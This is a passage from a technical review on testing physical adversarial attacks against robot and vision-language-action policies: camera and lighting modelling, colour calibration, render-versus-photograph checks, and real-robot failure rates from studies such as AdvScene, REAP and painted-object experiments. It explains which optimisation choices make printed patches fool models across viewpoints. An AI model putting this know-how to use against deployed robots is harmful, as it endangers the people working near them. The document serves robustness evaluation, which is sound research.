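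Researchers have included these changes in the search in several ways. *We Can Always Catch You* (2021) found that printed patches were on average about 30 of the 255 brightness levels darker than the digital originals, so it darkened and blurred the patch during optimisation. *Physical Adversarial Textures that Fool Visual Object Tracking* used a colour target to fit a scale and an offset for each colour channel before every real test. *TRAP* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small neural network to predict how a digital colour would appear on camera after printing, then used it while optimising patches against VLAs.

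### How much detail reaches the policy

A camera averages any detail smaller than a pixel. Shrestha and colleagues give a simple formula for the number of pattern spots across one pixel:

$$\rho = \frac{R\,g}{s}$$

The number of pattern spots per pixel is ρ = Rg/s, where R is the number of spots across the pattern, s is the pattern's width, and g is the width that one pixel covers on the object. Suppose a label 20 cm wide carries a pattern 512 spots across, and a camera 50 cm away has a 60-degree field of view and an image 640 pixels wide. Each pixel covers 0.9 mm, so ρ is about 2.3. If the robot's software shrinks the image to 224 pixels across, each pixel covers 2.6 mm and ρ rises to 6.6. If a renderer picked one spot per pixel instead of averaging them, the policy's input would contain speckles that the real camera blurs away.

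Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, reduced this loss by building patches from larger blocks of uniform colour. They displayed the patches on a screen in front of cardboard figures, at distances of 2 to 9 m, and measured how well a detector found the figures. The block patches outperformed an established patch at most distances. All the optimised patches tended to weaken with distance, with erratic exceptions. The screen avoided printing errors, so printed patches might do worse.

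Movement blurs the pattern further. An arm moving at 10 cm per second travels 3.3 mm during an exposure of 1/30 second, which smears the label over nearly four pixels in the 640-pixel image. At 2.6 milliseconds, the smear is less than a third of a pixel. Room lighting can therefore affect how much of a pattern the camera captures, even if the image stays equally bright.

### How the camera compensates for the room

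In a simplified model, the value V of a pixel in one colour channel is

$$V = 255 \cdot \min(1,\; w\,g\,t\,E)^{1/2.2}$$

Here E is the light reaching the pixel, t is the exposure time, g is now the gain (electronic amplification) and w is the white-balance multiplier for that channel. Pixel values in very bright areas stop at 255. The exponent, known as gamma, gives dark tones a larger share of the 255 levels.

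If the lamp dims to a tenth of its strength and the camera makes the exposure ten times longer, the pixel value V stays the same. In a simulator with a fixed exposure, the same dimming lowers a pixel value of 160 to 160 × 0.1^(1/2.2), or about 56. White balance compensates for colour in a similar way, by lowering the red multiplier under a reddish lamp. Dimming or tinting the light therefore tends to harm the robot's performance more in simulation than in a real room where its cameras adjust exposure and white balance automatically.

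Automatic control can also make a perturbation more harmful. When a wrist camera approaches a bottle painted mostly black, the bottle fills the frame and the camera lengthens its exposure, so a can beside the bottle may look pale in the image. A renderer with a fixed exposure would miss this effect. *Bracketing Shows the Way* (2026), a paper on camera-based navigation, notes that control methods that react to the latest image lag behind when the light changes quickly. A burst of sunlight can then produce a few washed-out frames.

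Exposure and white balance deserve attention before noise. Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022), in *Camera simulation for robot simulation*, removed parts of a camera model and measured the effect on the gap between simulation and reality. Large-scale changes in colour and scene affected this gap far more than small local artefacts did, and poor models of white balance, automatic exposure or lens distortion could cause such changes.

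The camera also affects whether an attack works. According to *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021), people who design physical attacks usually assume that the lens, sensor and image processing preserve the pattern. The paper's attacks exploit slight differences in processing to target individual types of camera. A pattern that works through a tester's phone may therefore fail through the robot's camera, or the other way round.

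### What happened when the room went dark

In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5× drop in environmental illuminance*, Cowling (2026) measured how much of a change in room light reached the policies. The robot was an SO-101, a low-cost arm, with one fixed camera in front and one on the wrist. It had 30 seconds to put a green ball in a basket while ignoring two red balls. Cowling trained four policies on the same 50 demonstrations, recorded at about 500 lux. Two were VLAs, SmolVLA and π0.5, and the other two were ACT and Diffusion Policy, which don't take written instructions.

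Each policy made ten runs in normal light on 5 November 2026 and ten from the same ball positions in low light the next day, 80 runs in all. For the low-light runs, Cowling switched off every lamp and screened the windows, which cut the light on the workspace from 519 to 45 lux.

| Policy | Successes, normal light | Successes, low light | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
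| ACT | 5/10 | 4/10 | −10 (−45 to +29) |
| SmolVLA | 2/10 | 1/10 | −10 (−42 to +24) |
| Diffusion Policy | 6/10 | 7/10 | +10 (−28 to +45) |
| π0.5 | 7/10 | 7/10 | 0 (−36 to +36) |
| All four | 20/40 | 19/40 | −2.5 (−23 to +19) |

The camera images suggest why so little changed. The front camera's mean brightness fell from 161.3 to 155.9, or 3%, and the wrist camera's from 161.6 to 130.4, or 19%. Gamma makes the loss of light look smaller than it was, so Cowling reversed it:

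$$\left(\frac{155.9}{161.3}\right)^{2.2} \approx 0.93, \qquad \left(\frac{130.4}{161.6}\right)^{2.2} \approx 0.62$$

The images therefore recorded about 7% and 38% less light, although a light meter at the two camera positions measured a more than tenfold drop. (The conversion is approximate because it treats the average of an image as a single pixel and assumes a gamma of exactly 2.2.) With a fixed exposure, the front camera's mean would have dropped to about 55. A simulator that dimmed its lamps by the same factor without adjusting the exposure would have tested the policies on much darker images than they received in the real room.

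Both cameras were on automatic exposure and white balance when Cowling checked them after the runs. These settings are the most likely explanation for the steady brightness, but Cowling ran no comparison with the exposure locked. The experiment also barely tested whether the policies can handle dark images, since they received hardly any.

The design has other limits. The day and the light's source, colour and direction all changed along with the light level. One operator, who knew the condition, placed the ball and scored every run. With ten runs per condition, the test would detect a true fall from 70% to 40% only about 12% of the time. The pooled result is more informative, and Cowling puts the probability of an average drop of 20 percentage points or more at 2.4%, and of 10 points or more at 19%.

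Cowling accidentally ran the low-light block for Diffusion Policy twice, ten minutes apart. Both blocks had seven successes, but the outcomes matched at only six of the ten ball positions. If every run had a 70% chance of success regardless of position, about 5.8 matches would be expected, because 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Position may still matter, since ten pairs are too few to rule it out and, across the two light levels, the outcomes matched in 29 of 40 pairs, compared with 23.6 expected by chance. Even so, the outcome changed at four positions when the policy and settings stayed the same and the light barely changed. A tester who compared one run beside a plain bottle with one beside a painted bottle could easily mistake such a change for the effect of an attack.

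*Color Equivariant Representations Enable Illumination Robust Diffusion Policies* (2026) describes a real-robot test with fixed camera settings, a control that Cowling's experiment lacked. Both cameras kept an exposure of 2,600 microseconds, zero gain and a white balance of 4,600 kelvin during the demonstrations and the tests in both lighting conditions, so less light on the bench produced a darker image. The person scoring the runs didn't know which policy was controlling the robot.

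*RoboLight* (2026) reports tests of Diffusion Policy on a real robot under precisely controlled changes in light colour, direction and intensity. The policy's prediction errors correlated with its success at each stage of the tasks, which suggests that lighting changes reduce success mainly by making the policy misjudge where objects are. Testers could check for this by measuring how far the gripper lands from the can, as well as counting failures.

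### Why simulated benchmarks disagree about lighting

*THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) ranks lighting among the three most damaging changes in its simulated tests, along with extra objects and the colour of the target object. By contrast, *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), which varied different things, reports success rates of 90–100% across large lighting changes and much greater sensitivity to the position of the wrist camera.

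*THE COLOSSEUM* gave three simulated directional lights a random colour, with red, green and blue each between 0 and 0.5. Under a strong red light of (0.5, 0.05, 0.05), for example, a green ball that reflects 10% of red, 60% of green and 10% of blue light would send back (0.05, 0.03, 0.005) and look dark red. The four trained policies had learned from 100 demonstrations per task without such changes. A real camera's automatic white balance might undo part of the shift, although Pumacay and colleagues found a correlation between simulated results and real trials under a colour-changing spotlight.

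Yang and colleagues shifted the light between warmer and cooler tones, added a strong lamp that cast moving shadows, and varied the intensity 500-fold. Their policies had trained on DROID, a large and varied collection of recordings from real robots. The two tasks were easy ones, putting a banana, or a banana and a cube, into a bowl. These are the success rates:

| Change | π0.5 | π0-FAST | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
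| Light colour | 96.7% | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| Shadows | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Dim light | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Overexposure | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| External camera moved | 85% | 45% | 50% |
| Wrist camera moved | 60% | 25% | 10% |

Only π0.5 succeeded in 90–100% of runs, although the text applies that range to the models in general. The oldest policy, π0, succeeded in 70% of runs in dim light and in none with shadows or overexposure. It may be sensitive to light, but it was also weak overall, with 5% success across the benchmark's 120 tasks. The table doesn't give unperturbed success rates for these two tasks, so it can't separate the two explanations. The percentages are also rough. Yang and colleagues note that with ten runs, a rate near 90% is uncertain by about 19 points either way.

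The 500-fold range is in lamp intensity, and the images may have varied much less. With a fixed exposure and a gamma of 2.2, a surface with a pixel value of 135 at the bright end of that range would have a value of 8 at the dim end, which is almost black. If the renderer adjusts its exposure, the policy receives images much closer to normal. A success rate of 90% would be remarkable with fixed exposure but fairly ordinary with adjusted exposure, so a lighting test should report pixel brightness as well as lamp intensity.

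Ranking lighting against camera position is harder still, because the two have no common unit and the ranking depends on how large each change is. It also depends on the policy. In *THE COLOSSEUM*, two policies that rebuild the scene in 3D from depth images were robust to moved cameras, while the policies that used only flat images were not. Cowling mentions a third simulated benchmark, LIBERO-Plus, where lighting changes did much less damage than viewpoint changes, and wrist cameras made policies more robust to lighting.

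### How much a colour mismatch distorts the results

Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, measured the effect of wrong colours in simulation. They scanned their workspace with a phone and rebuilt it with Gaussian splatting, but their policies had trained only on images from the robot's cameras, which record colours differently from the phone.

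To correct the colours, they rendered the scene from the positions of the fixed cameras and took photographs from the same positions. They then looked for the function f that brought each rendered colour p as close as possible to the photographed colour q at the same pixel:

$$\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert f(p_i)-q_i\rVert, \qquad f(p)=f_0+f_1p+f_2p^2$$

Each coefficient has separate values for red, green and blue. A quadratic curve gave the best balance between flexibility and overfitting. Zhang and colleagues then tested the same policies with and without this correction, and also with the correction but less accurate physics. The table gives the Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates:

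| Task | Full method | Without colour correction | With less accurate physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a soft toy | 0.944 | 0.805 | 0.694 |
| Routing a rope | 0.901 | 0.714 | 0.832 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 0.915 | 0.529 | 0.905 |

For the block, colour errors mattered far more than physics errors. The wrong colours probably affected some policies more than others, since a uniform drop in scores would not have lowered the correlation. This unevenness is a particular problem for claims about how policies rank. The mismatch came from an ordinary difference between a phone camera and a robot camera.

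These correlations are based on 16 to 27 runs per version of each policy, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues also did not test attack patterns. A single colour curve can correct a consistent difference between two cameras, but it can't add a missing highlight or predict how an automatic camera will respond when someone dims the lamp.

### A matching procedure

The camera settings used for the demonstrations are the starting point. To find out whether a policy tolerates dark or tinted images, testers need to lock the exposure, gain and white balance at those settings and keep the exposure fixed in the renderer. To predict how a robot with automatic cameras will perform, they need to leave the automation on and model it. The renderer can do this by scaling each frame towards a target brightness, with a delay of a few frames, before applying gamma. Cowling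 advises against changing settings between recording and testing, even to correct an apparent mistake, because the policy learned from images made with the original settings. Settings can also reset without warning when someone reconnects a camera, and logging them before every block of runs makes such changes detectable.

The next step is to print a colour chart on the same printer and paper as the attack, place it where the bottle will stand and photograph it with the robot's camera, since a scanner would measure only the printing error. If grey squares with digital values of 50 and 200 appear in the photograph as 70 and 170, a straight line through these points has a slope of 0.67 and an offset of 37. Black would then appear as 37 and white as 207, so the pattern would lose a third of its contrast. Testers fit a curve to some of the chart's colours, check it against the others, and apply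 it to the pattern while optimising it. They repeat this under each lighting condition, because an automatic camera may record the same colour differently in each.

Researchers should compare the brightness, contrast, saturation, colour balance and sharpness of the rendered and real test images with those of the training images, separately for each camera. In Cowling's experiment, the wrist camera's contrast was 40.3 in training, 34.3 in normal light and 31.6 in low light, so it changed more between training and normal light than between normal and low light. The front camera's images were 47% more saturated than the training images in normal light, but close to them in low light. Matching light meter readings would not have revealed either difference.

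Two images can share all these averages and still affect a policy differently. *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* (2022) therefore compares real and simulated images by running the same perception program on both. A tester can do the same with the policy itself by giving it a photograph of the plain bottle and a matching render. If the policy's movements for these two images differ by 4 mm, then a 5 mm shift caused by a painted bottle in the simulator is weak evidence of an attack.

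Testers should measure the reflectance of any surface that shows highlights. A gloss meter, a handheld instrument that measures mirror-like reflection at a set angle, lets them compare the printed paper with the real object. Without one, they can lock the exposure and photograph the object while moving the lamp around it in steps of about 10 degrees. They can then adjust the renderer's roughness and reflection strength until the highlights match those in the photographs in size, position and brightness. They should print the control texture on the same paper as the attack, so that glare affects both. Matte paper makes the match easier, but if the real bottle will be varnished, the test must include the varnish.

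## Comparing renders with photographs taken from the same positions

Even after careful matching of light, camera and materials, some differences between render and reality remain, and a tester needs to know whether they change the policy's behaviour. The easiest physical check is to build the perturbed object, photograph it from many positions, render it from the same positions and run the policy on both sets of images. If a painted bottle changes the movements the policy outputs for the renders but not for the photographs, the attack probably depends on the renderer. The check needs no robot runs, so one person can collect hundreds of photographs fairly quickly.

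### Why pixel scores are not enough

Subtracting a render from a photograph pixel by pixel penalises harmless errors. If the estimated camera direction is off by 0.3 degrees, an image 640 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view shifts by about three pixels, and edges no longer line up. *MS-GS* (2025), which presents a method for rebuilding scenes from a few photographs, reports that two standard pixel scores drop steeply with offsets of this size, while a score designed to follow human judgements of similarity hardly changes. Pixel scores can also miss errors that matter, because a slight colour error on a small patch barely affects the average over a whole image.

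Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, instead compared what vehicle detectors found in real driving images with what they found in renders from the same positions. They measured how far the two sets of detections agreed, including on mistakes. The renders came from a neural radiance field (NeRF), an older alternative to Gaussian splatting. Two of the detectors were almost equally accurate on real images, scoring 38.6 and 38.4, but their agreement scores were 55.4 and 76.6 on the same renders. Whether a render is good enough therefore depends on the model being tested, so testers need to run this check with their own policy.

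### How AdvScene puts a patch into a real scene

In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) ran this check on seven real scenes, with about 305 images per scene. The targets were three road signs (stop, slow and speed limit) and four everyday objects (a book, a binder, a laptop and an envelope). They first photographed each scene without a patch, rebuilt it with Gaussian splatting and chose one view as the anchor view. From that view, they computed a flat patch that made a vision transformer, a common type of image classifier, give a label of their choice. They then printed the patch, stuck it on the real object and photographed it from many positions. For each photograph, they estimated the camera's position and rendered the scene from there.

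Adding the patch to the rebuilt scene is the difficult part, because the computed patch exists only in the anchor image. Many arrangements of coloured blobs look right from that one position, including some in which the patch floats in front of the object. Yuan and Zhang recolour the blobs already on the object's surface without moving them. They also add many new blobs, because the old ones are too coarse for a detailed pattern. The new blobs start close to a plane fitted to the front of the object, and the software limits how far they can drift from it.

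An optimiser adjusts the blobs to reduce several errors at once. The two main ones are

$$L_{patch} = \frac{\sum_p M(p)\,|I(p)-I^{*}(p)|}{\sum_p M(p)}, \qquad L_{keep} = \frac{\sum_p (1-M(p))\,|I(p)-I^{0}(p)|}{\sum_p (1-M(p))}$$

Here p is a pixel in the anchor view, I is the current render, I* is the digital image with the patch, and I⁰ is the render without it. The mask M is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. Minimizing the first error makes the patch match I*, and minimizing the second keeps the rest of the scene unchanged. Further terms keep the surroundings unchanged from other viewpoints and keep the new blobs on the surface.

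Removing the new blobs from the method raises the error inside the patch from 0.127 to 0.333. Removing only the constraint that ties them to the surface lets them fit the anchor view slightly better, which lowers the patch error from 0.127 to 0.115. But they then fit the real geometry worse, and the depth error at other viewpoints rises from 0.124 to 0.135.

*R-PGA* describes a problem with optimising an attack directly on the blobs in basic Gaussian splatting. A blob's colour can change with the viewing direction, so the attack may show a different pattern from each side, which no printed surface can do. AdvScene also avoids this problem, because its patch is a finished flat image before it enters the scene.

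### Agreement overall and by viewing position

Yuan and Zhang measure agreement by comparing attack success rates:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - |r_{render} - r_{photo}|$$

The patch succeeded in 45.26% of the photographs and 45.96% of AdvScene's renders, a consistency of 99.30%. A flat overlay, tested for comparison, fits the digital patch to each view with a two-dimensional transformation and pastes it onto the render of the clean scene. The patch succeeded in 51.72% of the overlay images, a consistency of 93.54%. Judging by these totals, a tester might reasonably choose the simpler overlay.

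The results by distance and viewing angle show why that would be a mistake:

| Distance | Viewing angle | Photographs | Flat overlay | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 47.19% | 53.40% |
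| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |
| All | All | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

Close up and beyond 45 degrees, the real patch worked in only 0.19% of photographs, while the overlay predicted success in about 60%. The overlay's overall rate was only 6.5 points too high because underestimates in six groups of photographs, or bins, partly cancelled overestimates in the other two. A rate of 0.19% requires at least 513 photographs, since one success in a smaller set would round to a higher figure. If the seven scenes supplied about 2,100 photographs, the close, oblique bin held roughly a quarter or more of them and alone added at least 14 points to the overlay's overall rate.

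The overlay was wrong by an average of 19 points over the eight bins, and AdvScene by 6. An overall figure also depends on where the photographer stood, because bins with more photographs count for more. Researchers should therefore report agreement separately for each range of distance and angle, with the number of photographs in each.

Yuan and Zhang attribute the overlay's failure to its tendency to preserve the patch's front-facing appearance. A real flat patch seen from 75 degrees off-centre appears only about a quarter as wide as it does from the front. This explanation is probably incomplete, because at 1–3 m the real patch did best beyond 45 degrees. The close and distant oblique photographs may have come from different objects with stronger or weaker patches. Results for each scene would help settle this and give a better idea of the uncertainty, because hundreds of photographs of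 the same print on the same object are not independent tests.

AdvScene was less accurate than the overlay in both distant bins. At near-frontal angles beyond 3 m, it predicted 42.17% when the real rate was 24.70%. Yuan and Zhang suggest that errors in the rebuilt scene and the camera position matter more when the object covers few pixels. Printing could also contribute, since AdvScene copies the digital patch and not the printed one. Yuan and Zhang limited their later conclusions to near and medium distances. A wrist camera often works within a metre of the object, where AdvScene's largest error was 4 points, but with a lower-resolution camera the patch may cover too few pixels even at that distance.

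### Rates can match when individual images do not

Even within a bin, consistency compares only rates. Suppose the patch works in b photographs whose matching renders show it failing, and in c renders whose matching photographs show it failing. With n pairs in total,

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{|c-b|}{n}, \qquad \text{pair agreement} = 1 - \frac{b+c}{n}$$

In a set of 200 pairs, the patch might work in both images 60 times, in neither 80 times, only in the photograph 30 times and only in the render 30 times. It would then work in 45% of the photographs and 45% of the renders, so the consistency would be 100%, but the outcomes would match in only 70% of pairs. Unrelated images with the same rates would match about half the time. Yuan and Zhang's 99.30% consistency therefore doesn't show that AdvScene can predict whether the patch will work from a given position. Testers already have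 the matched pairs, so they can report pair agreement without collecting more data.

Biton and colleagues found that photographs of an unchanged scene differ from one another, so pair agreement also needs a reference point. A tester can take two photographs from each position and count how often the model's decision changes between them. If the two photographs lead to the same decision only 90% of the time, 88% agreement between renders and photographs is about as good as can be expected.

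### The operational envelope

After this check, Yuan and Zhang used AdvScene to map where patches work. They call the result the operational envelope, which is the set of viewing conditions in which the attack succeeds:

$$\mathcal{E} = \{\theta \in \Theta \mid S(\theta) = 1\}$$

Θ is the set of all conditions considered, and S(θ) is 1 if the attack works under condition θ and 0 if it doesn't. Each condition is nine numbers: three for the camera's orientation, three for its position relative to the object, and three for its zoom and the sideways and vertical shift of the image. An envelope is more useful than a single success rate because a robot's camera is in some positions far more often than others. A patch that works only from 40 cm straight ahead may be harmless to one robot but a serious problem for another.

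The main tests used 59 scenes from a collection of object recordings and 28 from driving recordings. In each scene, Yuan and Zhang changed one of the nine numbers at a time, using 91 values with three slightly varied versions of each, for 2,457 views. Attack success usually peaked near the anchor view and fell as the camera moved away. Because only one number changed at a time, the tests can miss the effects of combined changes. For example, a patch might still work after a 30-degree turn or at double the distance, but not with both changes.

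The envelope also depended on the scene and the model. A patch optimised for a book in one scene rarely worked on books in other scenes, where the success rate was close to the rate without a patch. Two object detectors reacted differently to the same changes of view. For attacks meant to cause any error or to hide an object, Yuan and Zhang subtracted the failure rate without a patch from the success rate, because a model may also fail to recognise an unpatched object from an awkward angle.

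Without EOT, the averaging over sampled changes, patches worked almost nowhere outside the anchor view. Weak EOT, with rotations of up to 5 degrees and size changes of up to 5%, helped only slightly. Strong EOT, with rotations of up to 20 degrees and sizes from 0.7 to 1.25 times the original, substantially widened the range of views where patches worked. Extending the rotations to 30 degrees and the sizes to 0.6 to 1.4 times the original brought no consistent gain.

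Geometric changes during training contributed most to the patches' success. Patches trained only on rotation, perspective, scaling, cropping and shifts worked from nearly the same viewing angles as those trained on the full set of changes. Patches trained only on blur, noise and image compression had success rates close to zero from most positions. Patches trained on the full set worked over a wider range of distances than those trained on geometric changes alone, so the other changes may help when combined with geometric ones.

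These comparisons used renders only, so they can't measure how much training with blur or noise helps with a real printer and camera. A penalty on colours that are hard to print made little difference to the envelope, but AdvScene never prints the patch in these tests, so they can't measure the benefit of printable colours.

### REAP: real photographs with a rendered patch

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, had earlier tackled the same problem by keeping real photographs and rendering only the patch. They prepared 14,651 road signs in street photographs. For each sign, they used reference points on its outline to work out how a flat patch would be distorted from the camera's position, which gives an overlay the correct narrowing at oblique angles. They also adjusted the patch to the light on the sign:

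$$P_{relit} = \alpha P + \beta$$

P is a pixel value in the digital patch, β is the sign's 20th-percentile pixel value, and α is the difference between the sign's 80th and 20th percentiles. If the 20th percentile is 0.2 and the 80th is 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, black in the patch becomes 0.2 and white becomes 0.6.

Simpler tests, which pasted a standard drawing of each sign onto random backgrounds, greatly overstated how often the attacks succeeded. Against one detector, a 10-by-10-inch patch succeeded on 73.1% of the drawn signs and 39.2% of the real signs in REAP, averaged over 11 sign shapes. The drawings were also a poor guide to which signs needed protection. Circular signs appeared far more vulnerable than medium-sized rectangular ones in the simpler test (98.8% against 50.8%), but less vulnerable in REAP (26.2% against 34.0%).

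In REAP, the lighting adjustment mattered more than the perspective correction. Another detector's accuracy under attack was 47.4 with the full method, 46.0 when the patch was only shifted and resized, and 30.6 without the lighting adjustment. This doesn't contradict AdvScene's results at oblique angles, because road signs usually face the traffic and so need less perspective correction.

Hingun and colleagues checked REAP's renders against 44 pairs of photographs of real signs, with and without a printed patch. They compared the positions of the patch's corners and its pixel values, but not the detectors' decisions. REAP's lower success rates are therefore still predictions about real attacks, though more realistic ones. REAP also shows each sign only from the position of its original photograph, so it can't show the range of camera positions from which a given patch works.

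### Running the check on a robot arm

An arm makes matched positions easier to obtain because its joints record where the gripper is. Wang and Liang (2026), in *Robot-Aligned 3D Gaussian Splatting for Precise Reaching with Wrist-Camera VLA Policies*, describe the necessary steps. They first measure the fixed offset between the gripper and the wrist camera, a procedure called hand–eye calibration. The camera's position and orientation then follow from those of the gripper:

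$$T_{camera} = T_{gripper}\, T_{offset}$$

The rebuilt scene has its own origin, orientation and scale, so they look for the scale s, rotation R and shift t that best map its camera positions c_i onto the robot's measured positions b_i:

$$\min_{s,R,t} \sum_i w_i \lVert sRc_i + t - b_i \rVert^2$$

The weights w_i give more influence to positions near the target, where small errors matter most. The calibration is checked by observing a flat surface from new positions and measuring how far the resulting 3D points lie from a fitted plane.

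In experiments on a computer motherboard, π0.5 reached the right component in 80.0% of trials after training on 1,500 rendered movements, compared with 58.7% after training on 150 demonstrations by a human operator. This suggests that the renders can be close enough to real wrist images for a policy to use. However, the comparison doesn't isolate image quality, because the rendered movements were also smoother and ten times as numerous.

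A robot policy outputs a movement instead of a label, so the tester has to compare movements. Four images from each position are enough: a photograph and a render of the plain bottle, and the same two of the painted one. Suppose painting the bottle changes the predicted movement from 0 to 5 mm left in the photographs, and from 1 to 7 mm left in the renders. The paint shifts the movement by 5 mm in the photographs and 6 mm in the renders, which is good agreement. Comparing only the painted images would mix the effect of the paint with the error the renderer introduces even for the plain bottle. If the policy's outputs are random, the tester should fix the random seed or average over several outputs.

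### What still photographs leave out

Yuan and Zhang didn't vary the light systematically, which matters because light can affect printed and digital patches differently. The earlier *Breaking the Illusion* (Schack, Petrovic and Saukh, 2024) compared physical and digital changes to one indoor scene with a printed patch. Rotating and resizing the patch produced similar trends in both, although the digital patch was stronger. But with the camera's exposure fixed, the printed patch stopped working when the scene became so bright that pixels saturated, while the digital version worked across the whole brightness range.

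Schack and colleagues also lit the scene with a coloured lamp and trained a small network to find the closest digital imitation of that lighting. In one example, the detector scored 0.40 under the real lamp and 0.14 in the imitation, which made the patch look much more harmful than it was. They trained the network on only 23 images, so a better lighting model might reduce the gap. Photographs taken under a single lamp would not have revealed either problem. To draw conclusions about other lighting, testers need matched photographs under each condition, and either a new reconstruction for each or a digital scene whose lighting they can change.

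In AdvScene, Yuan and Zhang also compared renders with matched photographs for only one classifier, the vision transformer they had used to design the patches. They had no photographs for their tests of other models. Lindström and colleagues' detectors responded very differently to the same renders, so the close agreement between renders and photographs for one vision transformer may not hold for a VLA.

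Finally, nothing moved in response to the model's decisions. On a robot, a successful attack takes the camera to positions the tester may not have photographed, and the render may be worse there. When Lindström and colleagues shifted the virtual camera 2 m from the recorded path, the agreement score of their most robust detector fell from 77.4 to 59.5, although unfamiliar views may explain some of this drop. A tester can reduce the problem by first running the attack in the simulator, then photographing the object from the positions the camera reached. Even then, separate images can't show how small errors compound over a complete run.

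## What rendered attacks did when built and shown to real robots

Few researchers have used a computer to design an attack, built it, and then counted how often a real robot failed. The table below gives failure rates from five studies that did. Lee and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues built painted objects or printed patches. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a single flat patch meant to disrupt many different VLAs. In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) interfered directly with a robot's cameras and microphone, using lasers, a projector, electromagnetic signals and ultrasound.

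| Study | Robot and policy | Real trials | Simulated | Real | Control on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, painted objects | Fetch, small neural network | 30 per object and setting | 80.6–85.4% | 60.0–76.7% | None reported |
| Chen and colleagues, painted objects | Franka Panda, unnamed VLA | 100 per task | 80.8–88.1% | 66.8–67.6% | Flat patches, but no rate for unpainted objects |
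| Wang and colleagues, flat patch | UR10e, presumably OpenVLA | 100 in total | Up to 100% | 43% | Only tasks the policy could already do |
| *When Robots Obey the Patch*, flat patch | Neither named | Three tasks, three times | 16.5–59.8% | 100% | Pictures of normal runs |
| *Phantom Menace*, projected light | Franka Panda, π0 | 10 | 9% | 90% | 10 normal runs, all successful |

The real robot failed less often than the simulated one in the first three studies and more often in the other two. The rows can't be averaged because the gap between simulated and real figures means something different in each.

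### Painted cubes and cylinders in front of a Fetch robot

Lee and colleagues optimised their textures in ManiSkill3, a simulation framework, using a floating gripper with a wrist camera and no arm. They varied the lighting during the search so that the textures would still work in a real room. They then built a painted cube and a painted cylinder and placed them in front of a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. In setting A, the policy had to reach a can of tomato soup, and in setting B, a cube-shaped object. They tested each painted object in 30 runs per setting, one for every combination of five gripper positions and six object positions.

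The gripper counted as having reached an object if it came within 10 cm and no other object was closer. This test is lenient, since a gripper 9 cm from a can is still some way from grasping it.

| Painted object | Setting | Simulated failures | Real failures | 95% interval for the real rate | Real runs ending at the painted object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | A | 80.6% | 22/30 (73.3%) | 56–86% | 18 |
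| Cylinder | A | 84.6% | 23/30 (76.7%) | 59–88% | 22 |
| Cube | B | 83.0% | 18/30 (60.0%) | 42–75% | 15 |
| Cylinder | B | 85.4% | 19/30 (63.3%) | 46–78% | 16 |

The paper gives only the percentages. The counts follow from the 30 runs, and the intervals come from Wilson's formula, which suits small samples:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

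Here p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the cube in setting B, p̂ = 0.6 and n = 30 give 0.42 to 0.75. (The formula treats the runs as independent draws from one set of conditions. These runs covered a fixed grid of positions, so the intervals are approximate.)

As with the cube, the simulated rates for the cylinder lie inside the intervals in setting A and above them in setting B. The fit in setting A only weakly supports the simulator, because a simulated rate of 60% would have fitted too. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to lighting, shadows and printing quality, but they did not measure these separately. Their explanation also does not explain why the drop was about 8 points in one setting and 22 or 23 in the other. Unlike the floating gripper, the real robot had an arm that could cast shadows and run into its joint limits.

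The rankings look worse at first. The cylinder caused more failures than the cube in both settings, in simulation and in reality. But setting B had the higher simulated rates and setting A the higher real ones. Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the conditions and ignores the sizes of the gaps, is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6\,(4+1+1+4)}{4 \times 15} = 0$$

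where d is the difference between a condition's simulated and real rank, and n is now the number of conditions.

Four conditions are too few for a correlation of zero to show much either way. Even a perfect match would happen by chance once in 24 times. The cylinder's real lead over the cube was only one run in each setting. The reversal of the settings is also uncertain. Averaged over both objects, the simulator predicted almost no difference between the settings, with rates of 82.6% in A and 84.2% in B. The real rates were 75.0% and 61.7%, a difference that may well be large, though its 95% interval runs from about −3 to +30 points.

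The best evidence that the textures worked as intended is that 71 of the 82 failed runs in the table (87%) ended with the gripper at the painted object. In simulation the share was 89%. If the cube's odd appearance had merely disrupted the policy, there would be no particular reason to expect the gripper to approach it.

This doesn't fully replace a control, because a plain cube might also attract the gripper, especially in setting B, where the target was a cube. If shape were the main cause, the painted cube should have attracted the gripper in more runs than the cylinder in B, but it did so in one fewer. In A, where the target was a cylindrical can, the painted cylinder attracted the gripper in four more runs than the cube, so shape may have contributed. The existence claim is therefore well supported, though 30 runs beside an unpainted cube would have supported it better.

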